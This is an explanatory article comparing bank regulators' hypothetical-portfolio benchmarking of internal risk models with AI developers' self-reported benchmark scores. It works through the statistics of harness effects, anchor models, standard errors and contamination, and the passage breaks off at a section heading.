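# Self-run shared tests on frozen models: when do they allow developers to be compared?

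## What a self-run shared test is

A self-run shared test is a way of comparing models whose owners keep them in-house. Every participant receives the same items, runs its own model on them and reports the results. Bank regulators have used the design since the early 2010s to compare the models banks use to estimate their own risks. AI developers use a looser version when they publish scores on common benchmarks. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post from November 2026, proposes also comparing developers by pretraining loss, a base model's average error in predicting the next piece of a text.

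In the bank version, 43 banks across the European Union entered the same imaginary trades into their own systems. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU regulator, had written trades in 105 instruments covering shares, interest rates, currencies, commodities and credit, which it also combined into larger portfolios. According to the EBA's *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026), the banks booked every position on 30 January 2025 and then did nothing to manage it. They reported what each instrument was worth at 5.30 p.m. on 6 February, and over two weeks in June they calculated how much each portfolio might lose.

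Some positions of this kind are simple. In an earlier exercise, the *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, included a portfolio of 30 three-month futures contracts on the FTSE 100, the index of large British companies. The 17 participating banks only had to assume that they bought the contracts on 10 May 2013 and held them. There could be little doubt about what each bank owned, but each still had to work out for itself how much the position could lose.

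The AI version usually has no organiser. In May 2026 Google published scores for its model Gemini 3.5 Flash. According to Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026), Google computed Gemini's results itself on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks. For rival models, it mostly copied the scores their developers had reported. A reader who compares the models is therefore often comparing several companies' separate runs of the same questions. The practice is common enough that Epoch AI, a research organisation, collects developers' own scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from their release papers, blog posts and documentation.

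### The models and the tests

A bank's capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs its losses. Regulators require more capital from a bank that takes more risk, and they measure that risk by risk-weighted assets, which are the bank's exposures scaled by how risky each one is. Some banks have their supervisor's permission to estimate that risk with their own statistical model, called an internal model.

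For trading positions, a standard output is value at risk (VaR). Regulatory VaR is the loss that a bank expects not to exceed in 99 out of 100 ten-day periods. Banks often calculate it by applying each day's market movements from the past year to their current positions, which gives about 250 daily gains and losses. They then take the loss at the edge of the worst 1% and multiply it by the square root of ten to convert it from a one-day to a ten-day figure.

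Suppose the one-day figure for the thirty FTSE contracts is £40,000, which gives a ten-day VaR of about £126,000. Another bank replays a longer period that includes a crash, finds a one-day figure of £64,000 and reports £202,000. The EBA notes that EU rules permit both lookback periods, provided the bank has agreed its choice with its supervisor. The capital calculation then multiplies VaR by at least three, so the second bank needs more shareholders' money to hold the same contracts.

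An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually with a reference answer or a grading rule for each. Bank supervisors use the word differently. The EBA calculates its "benchmark values" from the figures that banks submit, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EBA consults on amending ITS on benchmarking of internal models* (2026). A bank therefore learns how far its figures are from its peers', but not how far they are from a correct answer, since no reference answer exists for, say, the VaR of thirty futures contracts.

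A model's score also depends on the software around it. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* defines a harness as the code that runs a model on a benchmark and grades its performance. More than two dozen harnesses exist. A task such as repairing a program also needs a scaffold, which is code that lets the model open files, run commands, keep notes and try again. In practice, harnesses and scaffolds are not always distinct. For SWE-Bench Pro, Google used an internal version of its Antigravity harness, which rivals would not have had.

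Scores can also depend on elicitation, the effort a developer makes to get a model to perform as well as it can. A developer can word the prompts more helpfully, add tools, or allow more attempts and more computing power. On OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of computer use, Google allowed Gemini at most 100 steps and a single attempt per run, and averaged the scores from five runs. A developer that allowed more steps might get a higher score from an equally able model.

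### Shared items, a frozen model and a self-run

When all participants use the same test items, differences in their results can't be due to one having an easier test. Banks' real trading portfolios differ, so an outsider cannot tell whether a bank that reports low risk holds safe positions or has a lenient model. If every bank values the same positions, any difference must come from the model or how the bank ran it. The Basel Committee describes this as controlling for portfolio composition.

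A self-run shared test works only if all participants read the items the same way. The Basel instructions specified the hour of valuation and when an option expires if its expiry date falls on a holiday, and banks had to record any further assumptions they made. For the same reason, the EBA collects market values months before it collects risk figures. A bank whose price falls outside the middle half of all submissions may have misread the trade, and its supervisor can ask it to price the instrument again.

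Freezing the model means keeping its parameters and declared settings unchanged from a stated date until the test ends. This prevents participants from adjusting the model after seeing the items and ties the result to one identifiable model. The EBA lists half-implemented models, such as one whose pricing module the bank is still testing, among the possible causes of differing results. When a bank freezes its model, the method and the positions stay fixed, but the model still takes in market prices, which change every day of the exercise.

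The scope of a freeze is harder to define for AI models. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates a system's identity conditions from its operational context. The identity conditions include its architecture, parameters, name and version, and whether it is a base model or a fine-tuned variant. The operational context includes the access method, configuration settings, auxiliary tools, the budget of tokens or queries, and the hardware. Google's evaluation specifies an exact model identifier and default sampling settings, which fixes the identity and a small part of the context. A developer who froze only the parameters could still change nearly everything in the operational context between test items.

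The freeze also limits which elicitation techniques a developer can use. OpenAI's post includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning among the techniques that draw out a model's latent capabilities. Both change the parameters, so a developer must finish them before the stated date and can adjust only prompts, tools and budgets afterwards. A freeze does not undo contamination, which occurs when a model has trained on the test questions. If the questions were public before the date, the model may have trained on them and can reproduce memorised answers while frozen.

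Sharing the test and freezing the models each remove a possible explanation for a difference in results. Letting participants run the test themselves adds some back, because each organisation brings its own software, habits and staff. But it also ensures that the model tested is the one in use, whereas a regulator who rebuilt a bank's model from its documentation would be testing a copy. Most banks in the EBA exercise take their valuations straight from the front-office systems that support actual trading. The EBA regards this as best practice because it keeps the exercise close to the bank's real activity.

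### Three designs that look alike

In a hypothetical portfolio exercise, such as those of the EBA and the Basel Committee, the positions are the same for every bank, and only the banks' models and how they run them differ.

In a stress test, banks share a scenario. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, the law professor Kathryn Judge describes the usual arrangement, in which the regulator supplies an adverse scenario, perhaps a jump in unemployment with large falls in asset values, the bank supplies its data, and the regulator's own model calculates whether the bank would remain well capitalised. Banks also run stress tests with their internal tools, and only these count as self-run. Either way, the same scenario is applied to a different balance sheet at each bank. The adverse scenario in EBA's *2025 EU-wide stress test results* (2025) combines entrenched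 trade fragmentation, higher inflation and persistent supply shocks. It would probably hurt a bank that lends to exporters more than one that gives mortgages to civil servants, even if the two banks had identical models.

In both an AI benchmark and the bank exercise, each participant runs its own model on the same items, but the model serves a different purpose. A bank uses its internal model as an instrument to measure a position. In an AI benchmark, the model is what is being measured, and the instrument is the harness with its settings and grading.

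A spread of results therefore means different things in the two fields. When banks report very different risks for thirty identical futures contracts, the spread must come from inconsistency between the banks' measurements. This inconsistency is not necessarily a mistake. The Basel Committee's standards deliberately leave banks some flexibility, and the Committee considers some diversity desirable because the financial system could become less stable if all banks modelled risk in the same way. It objects to excessive variation, which undermines trust in capital ratios. The Committee did not try to judge which bank's modelling was correct or how much variation would be acceptable. It also warned that hypothetical portfolios show only the potential variation in risk-weighted assets, because no bank holds those portfolios.

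When AI models score very differently on the same questions, the most likely reason may be that some are better at answering them, which is what the benchmark is meant to measure. The size of the spread is therefore not evidence for or against the comparison. If one developer allows a strong model few steps and another allows a weaker model many more, both might score 70% despite a real difference in ability. Or every developer's model might have trained on the leaked questions, in which case the scores would all be high and close together, but worthless. A bank supervisor can at least treat similar results from banks on identical positions as a sign of consistency, though the banks can also all make the same error. Interpreting the spread among AI developers' scores requires separating differences in ability from the effects of testing conditions and leaked questions.

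### What the comparison has to decide

Carro and colleagues list several purposes of evaluation, including tracking progress, comparing systems and estimating risks. For self-run tests, it helps to separate three questions: which model scores higher, who has crossed a threshold, and which organisation measures more carefully. An error that is acceptable when answering one of these questions can invalidate the answer to another.

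Suppose model A would score 62 and model B 55 if one careful tester ran both under the same conditions. If each developer's harness adds five points, the published scores are 67 and 60, which are both wrong but still rank the models correctly. If instead B's developer alone gains ten points from a better scaffold, B appears to lead by 65 to 62. A ranking can thus survive errors that all participants share, but only if the remaining differences in test conditions shift the scores by less than the gap between the models. That leaves some room when the gap is seven points but hardly any when it is one.

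A threshold tolerates less error than a ranking. If the limit is 58, the five points that were harmless before put B over the limit when it should be under. Participants therefore have to agree on the level of the scores as well as their order, and the nearer a model is to the limit, the more closely they have to agree. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks that use such limits. Under these frameworks, developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks, such as helping people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons of mass destruction, and connect test results to decisions about development and deployment. For a test of that kind, weak elicitation is the dangerous error because it makes a capable model look safe. OpenAI wants its loss measure to serve both for comparing developers and for setting common limits that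 they commit not to cross, but the limits might require more accurate numbers than the comparison does.

Disagreement between organisations' results can help show which of them measures more carefully, but only if they all measured the same thing. The bank exercise meets this condition by design. Ordinary AI scores do not. If one developer reports 67 for its model and another reports 60 for a different model, nobody can tell whether either was careless. Both developers would have to test the same model, called an anchor model, and know how much their own results vary from run to run. Even then, the outlier may be the one that got it right. The EBA therefore treats an outlying bank as a case to look into, and sends a list of outliers to the national supervisors, who take the matter up with the banks.

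### Why participants run the tests themselves

EU law requires supervisors to assess banks' internal approaches every year. When it announced the latest results, the EBA (2026) said its exercise was meant to spot undue variability, promote best practice and keep a level playing field. These purposes all concern the model a bank actually uses, which is tied to the bank's own systems and data. To run the exercise centrally, the EBA would need working copies of 43 of these models. A regulator can use its own model for a stress test, where the main question is whether the bank has enough capital, but the result would reveal little about the bank's modelling. Judge notes that the tests banks run themselves give a separate view of how good their risk management is.

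Besides the practical difficulties, AI developers have secrets to protect. A developer that gives an outside tester its model's parameters risks losing its most valuable property, and a tester that gives a developer confidential questions risks having them used to train the next model. In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced an attempt to avoid both risks by running confidential benchmarks on a Gemini Flash Lite model inside a cryptographic "box". Arranging this test of one model required the company and four outside partners, including the Singapore AI Safety Institute.

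Scores for unreleased models are even more sensitive. When Anthropic let the evaluation group METR review its internal data in 2026, co-founder Sam McCandlish said the sensitive material included benchmark scores for unreleased models, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic redacted much of what METR had learned about the causes of Anthropic's speed-up, partly for commercial reasons and partly to avoid showing others how to go faster.

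Cost is another reason developers run these tests themselves. IBM Research reports an estimate of up to $370,000 for reproducing the results in one shared database of AI evaluations, excluding agents, reasoning models and repeated runs, which need far more computing. The developer already has the computers and usually knows best how to get its model to perform well.

A developer that runs its own test has an interest in the result, which is why people dispute who should run the tests. A bank is tempted only to underestimate its risk, because a lower estimate reduces its capital requirement. A developer gains from a high score on a coding benchmark but from a low one on a test for dangerous capabilities, so no single correction for bias would fit both.

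## Separating the model from the test conditions and from chance

Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 75% on a shared test. The model accounts for part of that figure. The harness and settings, the difficulty of the items and luck account for the rest. Statisticians separate such influences by writing the score as a sum with one term for each:

score = μ + M + C + MC + I + e

Here μ is the average over all models, conditions and items. M is how far this model lies above or below the average model, and C is how much the participant's test conditions raise or lower scores in general. MC is the interaction, an extra gain or loss specific to this model under these conditions. I is how easy the item is. The remainder, e, includes chance variation in a single run and any extra difficulty this model has with an item that is easy for most models.

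Suppose μ is 60 and a model is 8 points better than average. If the harness adds 4 points to any model and a further 3 to this one, the model will score about 75 over many items of ordinary difficulty.

Several research groups now fit sums of this kind to AI scores. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) includes terms for the item, the prompt, the model and their interactions, and counts each harness as a different prompt. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) does much the same for benchmarks of AI agents. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of medical tasks, has the cleanest design. It pairs every model with every harness and repeats each run. A model's effect is then its mean score over all harnesses minus the grand mean, and a harness's effect is calculated the same way over all models. The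 repeated runs show how much of the remaining variation is due to chance.

### One model per participant

A self-run test fills very little of that grid. Lab 1 runs model 1 in harness 1, lab 2 runs model 2 in harness 2, and nobody runs model 1 in harness 2. Averaged over the items, each lab's score is

μ + (M + C + MC) + average I + average e

More items give better estimates of the two averages at the end but do not change the bracket. In the example above the bracket is 15, made up of 8, 4 and 3. The same score would also come from a model 15 points better than average in an ordinary harness, or from one 2 points better than average in an excellent harness. With 50,000 items the developer would know the 15 very precisely but still would not know how much each part contributes to it.

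Hardy and colleagues state the general condition for an additive statistical model, meaning one without the interaction term. Their condition can be shown as a graph with a dot for every model and every set of conditions, and a line wherever somebody has run that model under those conditions. The data can determine the difference between two models only if a path of lines joins them. If one model's effect goes up by five points, the scores stay the same only if the effects of the conditions it ran under go down by five, and then the effect of every other model that ran under those conditions must go up by five too. All the models along a connected path therefore rise together, and the differences between them don't change. Where no path joins two models, one can rise without the other and still fit the observed scores. A self-run test with ten participants produces ten separate lines and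 no path between any two models.

Labour economists have the same difficulty when they ask whether a firm pays well because it is generous or because it employs able people. *Optimal Estimation of Two-Way Effects under Limited Mobility* (2025) explains that they can compare two firms' pay policies only if some workers have moved between them, directly or through other firms. A Bayesian analysis produces an estimate even for unconnected models, but Hardy and colleagues point out that this estimate rests on the prior assumptions, since the data contain no evidence about how those models compare.

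Some questions can be answered without separating the model from its test conditions. A customer who will buy the model together with its scaffold wants to know how the two perform together. Hardy and colleagues measured how much the distinction matters with a reliability coefficient, the share of the variation in scores that reflects the differences one wants to rank. On nine agent benchmarks, it was between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking the models themselves. Likewise, a bank's capital requirement follows from the figure its whole apparatus produces, whatever the cause. The supervisor needs to separate the causes only when it asks why a bank is an outlier. The EBA's early check of market values helps a little with that, because a bank that passes it has probably not misread the trade.

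Separating the model from the test conditions often matters a great deal for AI developers. A limit on dangerous capabilities concerns what a model could do when other people use it with their own scaffolds, and a developer's result under its own test conditions can be a poor guide to that.

### Repeatability and reproducibility

Chemists and engineers have long compared measurements from different laboratories, and their standard treatment is ISO 5725, from the International Organization for Standardization. It uses a shorter sum, because all the laboratories measure the same thing:

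result = m + B + e

In this sum m is the general mean, B is the laboratory's own bias and e is random error. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (1994) defines two sets of conditions for studying the spread. Under repeatability conditions, one operator in one laboratory applies the same method to identical items with the same equipment within a short time. Under reproducibility conditions the method and the items stay the same, but the laboratories, operators and equipment differ. The repeatability variance is the variance of e alone. If B and e are independent, the reproducibility variance is the sum of both:

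σ²(reproducibility) = σ²(between laboratories) + σ²(repeatability)

Suppose many laboratories test the same AI model. Repeated runs within a laboratory have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the laboratories' biases have a standard deviation of 3. The reproducibility standard deviation is then √(9 + 1), or about 3.2 points. For both repeatability and reproducibility, ISO also defines a limit that the gap between two single results should stay within 95% of the time. If errors are normally distributed, the limit is about 2.8 times the relevant standard deviation. Two runs by one laboratory should therefore agree to within about 2.8 points, but two runs by different laboratories only to within about 8.8. A developer that repeats its own test and publishes the small spread in scores as its margin of error has measured only repeatability.

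ISO notes that the 95% figure may be quite inaccurate when fewer than 30 laboratories take part. The EBA's exercise had 43 banks, but only a handful of companies train the most advanced AI models. The standard also defines B relative to the average of all the laboratories, so B leaves out any error they all share.

The larger obstacle to borrowing the method is that it assumes everyone measures identical items in the same way. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), the current edition, keeps this condition from the old one. Banks in a hypothetical portfolio exercise would all assess the same position, but each would use its own method. AI developers don't even measure the same item, as if each laboratory had tested the tap water in its own town, so nobody can read the spread of their scores as a reproducibility variance.

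### The standard error of a difference

Chance is easier to deal with than test conditions, because its size follows from the number of items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items of a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that its makers could have asked. If a model answers a share p of n independent items correctly, the standard error of its score is

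SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side gives a 95% confidence interval. For two models, A and B, the simplest standard error of the difference is

SE(A − B), unpaired = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²)

If two developers' models score 78% and 75% on the same 500 items, their standard errors are 1.85 and 1.94 points, and the unpaired standard error of the difference is about 2.7 points. The 95% confidence interval for the 3-point lead runs from about −2 to +8 points.

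The unpaired formula ignores the fact that both models faced the same items. If a batch of unusually easy questions flattered A, it flattered B as well. Pairing removes this shared luck by taking the difference on each item first and then averaging the differences. It is equivalent to

SE(A − B), paired = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 × r × SE(A) × SE(B))

where r is the correlation between the two models' results across the items. In the sum at the start of this section, pairing cancels the item term I and leaves only the errors e. With r = 0.5 the standard error in the example falls to about 1.9 points. The lead is still not statistically significant, since 3 is only about 1.6 times 1.9.

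A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb on many benchmarks, the variance of the paired difference is about equal to the variance of one model's score. For two models of similar accuracy, this implies a correlation near 0.5.

Developers who report separately usually give up this gain. Miller notes that an analyst who has only two scores and their standard errors can run the unpaired test, even if the developers used different random subsets of the questions. The paired test requires each model's result on each question, so both developers must share those results with each other or with a third party. A list of 500 passes and fails can be shared without the text of any question. Miller recommends that anyone who tests several models publish the paired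 differences, their standard errors and the correlations.

Differences in test conditions add to the sampling uncertainty. Suppose each developer's harness and settings shift its score by an unknown amount with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that the two shifts are independent. The difference between the shifts then has a variance of 9 + 9 = 18. Adding the paired sampling variance of about 3.6 gives a total variance of about 21.6, so the standard error is √21.6, or about 4.6 points.

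| Items | Chance only, unpaired | Chance only, paired | Paired, with test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| 5,000 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 4.3 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 4.2 |

Making the test ten times longer cuts the paired sampling error by two-thirds but reduces the full error by only about 0.4 points. The full error cannot fall below √18, about 4.2 points, however long the test is, so a lead would have to exceed 8 points to be significant.

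A longer test can mislead more. With 5,000 items, an analyst who accounts only for chance will find that the 3-point lead equals five standard errors and call it beyond doubt. If the shifts are normally distributed, the analyst's supposed 95% interval contains the true difference between the models about 58% of the time with 500 items and about 22% of the time with 5,000. Messing found this pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of AI answers. Ordinary confidence intervals contained the right value less often as the number of items grew.

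Hardy and colleagues found the same kind of ceiling in their agent benchmarks. Unlimited similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10, and on Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, only from 0.148 to 0.153. Many of the models they studied shared a scaffold, and a scaffold that raises every model's score by the same amount doesn't change the ranking. The problem is worse in self-run tests where every developer uses its own scaffold. Even a scaffold that would help every model equally then changes the measured difference between developers, because only one developer's model gets the benefit.

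#### What counts as chance

The example assumed 500 independent items, but many benchmarks have fewer independent items than questions. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may fail every question on it. When Miller treated each passage as a cluster, the standard error on DROP was three times what the simple formula gives. A bank exercise with a dozen options on one share index probably has the same weakness.

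Chance also affects results within a single item, because an AI model can answer the same question differently on each run. Wang found that in paired comparisons this run-to-run noise is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Averaging several runs reduces it. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that a typical pair of models must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable without pairing or averaging, by 8 points with pairing, and by 2 to 4 points with both.

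How much of this noise belongs in the error bar depends on the claim. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. If only the exact questions matter, the choice of questions adds no error and only run-to-run noise remains. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. Most people who quote a benchmark score probably have generalized accuracy in mind.

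Averaging a hundred runs in the same harness gives a very precise score for the model in that harness, but it doesn't remove the effect of the test conditions on that score.

### The anchor model

Linking the participants in the diagram of models and conditions does help, and they can do this by all testing a common anchor model as well as their own models. The simplest choice is probably a model whose parameters anyone can download, because a developer could change a model that it serves only through its own website.

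Suppose lab 1 scores its own model at 82 and the anchor at 70. Lab 2 scores its own model at 80 and the anchor at 64.

| | Own model | Anchor | Own model minus anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab 1 | 82 | 70 | 12 |
| Lab 2 | 80 | 64 | 16 |

On the raw scores, model 1 leads by 2 points. But the anchor, which is the same model in both labs, scores 6 points higher in lab 1. Apart from chance, that difference must come from the labs' conditions, so lab 1's set-up seems to add 6 points more than lab 2's. Subtracting the anchor's score from the model's score within each lab removes C, which is in both scores, and leaves the model's lead over the anchor. Model 2 leads the anchor by 16 points and model 1 leads it by 12, so model 2 is now ahead by 4.

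The correction makes the comparison less precise, because four scores now contribute noise instead of two. With 500 items and correlations of 0.5 throughout, the corrected difference has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the 4-point lead is suggestive at best. This error is still preferable to the one the anchor removes, which no number of items can reduce. With 5,000 items, the standard error would fall to about 0.9 points.

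### When conditions favour one model

The correction assumes that a lab's test conditions shift all models' scores equally. The labs' scores on the anchor differ by 6 points, so the correction works only if their conditions also contribute 6 points to the difference between their own models' scores.

Whether test conditions affect two models equally depends on the scale used to measure the effect. A harness that adds 6 points to a model at 64% cannot add 6 points to a model at 97%. Statisticians therefore often assume equal shifts in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of passes to fails, and Hardy and colleagues use that scale. On that scale, model 2 still leads in the example, but by only about 2 points under either lab's conditions. The choice of scale matters less when the anchor's score is close to those of the models being compared. An anchor that scores near 0% or 100% provides almost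 no information about the conditions.

Tuning is a more serious threat. A developer writes its prompts, tools and scaffold while watching how its own model behaves, so the result may suit that model better than any other. Suppose lab 2's set-up gives model 2 a bonus of 6 points that the anchor doesn't receive. Then model 2's fair lead over the anchor is 10 points, model 1's is still 12, and the raw order was right. The same four published scores fit both this case and the earlier one. In the notation of the sum, subtracting the anchor's score removes C but leaves MC. The corrected difference is valid only if each lab's set-up favours its own model over the anchor by the same amount, which may be zero. A lab could also inflate its own model's lead by running the anchor carelessly, which would lower the anchor's score.

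Experiments that change only the test conditions give reason to doubt that those conditions shift all models' scores equally. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a comparison on tasks for general assistants, a statistical test firmly rejected the hypothesis that scaffolds affect all models alike. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), the average effect of the scaffold was small, but it reached 47.5 points for one model on one benchmark. The evidence for a home advantage in particular is weaker. *Harness or Model?* (2026) compares two vendors' own coding harnesses with a neutral one on 80 tasks each and finds no clear average advantage, though with so few tasks it could have missed a moderate one. For one of the models, Opus 4.8, the vendor's harness was better on one kind of work and worse on another, so an anchoring correction derived from one kind of task may have the wrong sign on another.

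More anchors help up to a point. With ten labs and one separate anchor there are twenty average scores, and the additive model has twenty unknowns: the grand mean, ten differences between the eleven models and nine between the ten sets of conditions. The additive model therefore fits perfectly whether or not each set of conditions shifts every model's score equally, as it assumes. A second anchor adds ten scores but only one unknown, which allows nine independent checks on that assumption. If lab 1's set-up beats lab 2's by 6 points on one anchor and by 1 point on the other, and chance would not explain the difference, the shifts are not equal. The size of the disagreement then gives a rough error bar for the correction.

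Adding more anchors, though, can't show how well a lab's set-up suits its own model. Any advantage from that fit affects only the lab's score for its own model, where it is mixed with the model's ability. To separate the two, someone has to run model 2 outside lab 2's set-up. This could be lab 1, an outside evaluator, or lab 2 itself using a neutral harness that all participants share. Where several evaluators have tested the same AI model, their results show how much such set-ups can differ in practice.

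### Measurement invariance

Everything so far has taken for granted that the test measures the same ability in every model, and that only its accuracy is in question. Psychologists call this requirement measurement invariance. They need it when they give one questionnaire to people from different cultures, who may understand the questions differently. A test is invariant if participants with the same underlying ability have the same chance of every possible score, whichever group they belong to:

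P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability)

In a self-run test, each participant's model is its own group. Suppose two models would each solve 60% of fresh questions, but one has trained on 100 of the 500 test items and remembers all the answers. It scores 100% on those and 60% on the rest, or 68% overall. The anchor can't correct for the extra 8 points, because the model would gain them in any lab's harness. The error bars don't include them either. Messing notes that a decomposition of variance shows how stable a measurement is, but that whether it measures the right thing is a separate question that needs outside evidence.

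Invariance can also break without contamination. A coding task that demands an unusual output format measures programming ability in a model that knows the format, but in one that doesn't, it also measures the ability to follow the format. The two banks that replayed different periods for the thirty FTSE contracts are a milder case, since each correctly answered a slightly different question.

Item-level results allow a partial check. Suppose two models both score 75% on a test that is half old public questions and half new ones. One scores 75% on each half, while the other scores 90% on the old questions and 60% on the new. An analyst would suspect that the second model had seen the old questions, but it might instead be better at the subjects they cover. Psychologists can usually settle such doubts by testing hundreds of people in each group, but a developer enters only one model, or at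 most a few.

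## Hypothetical portfolios valued by many banks

Bank regulators publish enough detail from their exercises on trading positions to trace part of the variation between banks' results to its causes. Following a single position through one exercise shows where most of that variation arises.

### One position from start to finish

Portfolio 1002 in the EBA's 2025 exercise was a holding of shares in Bayer, a German drugs and chemicals company. Banks had little to decide, because the EBA fixed the currency of the results and told them to ignore the cost of funding the position and, as far as possible, the risk that a trading partner might default.

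Banks first reported what the shares were worth on 6 February 2025. Anyone can look up a share price, so a bank that gets this figure wrong has probably misread the position. After the EBA removed extreme values, the answers from 28 banks lay between €212,000 and €212,800.

The banks used their approved internal models to calculate ten-day value at risk (VaR) for each day from 2 to 13 June, and the EBA averaged each bank's figures. For the Bayer shares, these averages ranged from €26,651 to €84,707, roughly a factor of three, although the banks' valuations of the shares agreed to within 0.4%.

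The exercise also covers stressed VaR and the incremental risk charge. Stressed VaR estimates losses in the same way as VaR, but uses market movements from a one-year period of severe stress. Each bank chooses this period to suit its own real portfolio, and most choose one that includes either 2008–2009 or 2011. The incremental risk charge applies to bonds and similar credit positions. It estimates what a bank could lose over a year if issuers default or their credit ratings change, at a confidence level of 99.9% instead of 99%.

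Before calculating its benchmarks, the EBA excludes any figure more than two truncated standard deviations from the median. The truncated standard deviation leaves out values below the 5th and above the 95th percentile, so that one extreme figure cannot widen the permitted range. For the Bayer shares, the median VaR was €55,636 and the truncated standard deviation €15,455, which gives a permitted range of about €24,700 to €86,500. Up to 2019, the EBA excluded a bank's risk figures when its market value for the portfolio was an outlier. That rule discarded some sound risk figures and kept some extreme ones, so the EBA now checks the risk figures directly.

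To measure how far the remaining banks disagree, the EBA uses the interquartile dispersion (IQD):

IQD = |(Q75 − Q25) / (Q75 + Q25)|

Q25 and Q75 are the 25th and 75th percentiles of the banks' figures. For the VaR of the Bayer shares they were €50,527 and €70,897, so the IQD is 20,370 divided by 121,424, or 17%. The bank at the upper quartile reported 40% more risk than the bank at the lower quartile.

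The IQD ignores the top and bottom quarters of the results, so typing errors hardly affect it, but a bank with a seriously deficient model hardly affects it either. It is also misleading when the figures are close to zero. One equity portfolio had an IQD of 93% for VaR, although the banks' figures ranged only from 0 to 151.

Banks agree less on the market values of more complicated positions. In 2024 the average IQD for currency positions was 19%. The EBA then clarified how banks should book forward contracts, which are agreements to exchange currencies later, and in 2025 the average was 3%. Banks still misread other instructions. For example, some report bond prices without the interest that has built up since the last payment, which they are required to include.

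### The Basel Committee's three exercises

The Basel Committee measures spread by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If results are normally distributed, this coefficient is about one and a half times the IQD. The coefficient for the VaR of the Bayer shares was 27%.

In the Basel Committee's first exercise, published in January 2013, fifteen internationally active banks applied their models to 26 mostly simple portfolios over 20 trading days. Part of the spread in the resulting capital requirements came from supervisors, who can raise the multiplier on a bank's VaR and stressed VaR above the minimum of three. The multipliers in this exercise went up to 5.5. The coefficient of variation was 31% with the banks' actual multipliers and 23% when the Committee set them all to three. Supervisors' decisions therefore accounted for about a quarter of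 the spread, and the rest came from the models or from errors that nobody had caught.

In June 2013 the Committee repeated the exercise with 17 banks from nine jurisdictions and added more complex positions. Supervisors later visited six of the banks to ask about their models. For a portfolio that combined the simple and complex positions, the capital requirement ranged from €6.3 million to €19.7 million, with a coefficient of variation of 26%. This time, using equal multipliers raised the coefficient to 30% rather than lowering it, perhaps because some supervisors had imposed higher multipliers on banks whose models gave low figures. The Committee concluded that the vast majority of the variation came from the modelling choices that its standards allow.

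It also measured the effect of three of these choices. The Committee used data from the banks to recalculate every bank's VaR with the same length of data period, the same method of reading off the worst 1% and the same treatment of the ten-day horizon. The spread fell by about a third. The other two-thirds came from differences in the daily profits and losses that the banks had simulated for the same positions.

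Banks also disagreed about how much risks offset each other. A portfolio's VaR is usually lower than the sum of the VaRs of its parts, because the parts rarely all lose money at once. Banks' estimates of this reduction for the combined portfolio ranged from 60% to 87%. If the VaRs of the parts added up to €10 million, one bank would report €4 million for the whole portfolio and another €1.3 million. Results for diversified portfolios were still generally closer together than results for single positions, because peculiarities in how banks modelled individual positions mattered less.

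The Committee gives no figure for the effect of misread instructions. It queried doubtful results and removed any that the bank could neither confirm nor correct, so the published spread leaves out the errors it found. It also warned that 17 banks were too few for robust statistics about which modelling choices matter most. Its ranking of the causes therefore combines statistical tests with expert judgement. For VaR, the length of the data period ranked among the strongest causes, as it had in the first exercise.

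At the end of 2014, 19 banks from 10 jurisdictions took part in a Basel Committee exercise on a different risk, counterparty default. When a derivative contract gains value for a bank, the other party in effect owes the bank money and might default before paying. To estimate how large this exposure could become, the bank simulates thousands of possible market paths, values the contract along each path and averages the exposures at each future date. Banks' estimates for single trades could differ substantially, but for more realistic sets of trades with one counterparty, most banks' estimates were between 50% and 150% of the median.

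The Committee judged this variability roughly comparable to what it had found for market risk. It named both modelling choices and supervisory practices as key causes, but did not estimate in its summary how much each contributed. Some of the modelling differences were mundane. Banks must recalibrate these models at least quarterly, and those that did so more often produced results closer together, particularly for currency and equity trades. Banks simulated between 1,000 and 10,000 paths, and those that used at least 5,000 typically agreed somewhat better. However, banks that divided the year into more time steps got more variable results.

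The 2014 exercise also included a control. Banks calculated a related capital charge, which covers changes in the counterparty's creditworthiness, once with their own exposure estimates and once with a standard set of exposures that the Committee supplied. Any spread between banks in the second calculation must come from the steps after exposure estimation.

### The EBA's 2025 exercise

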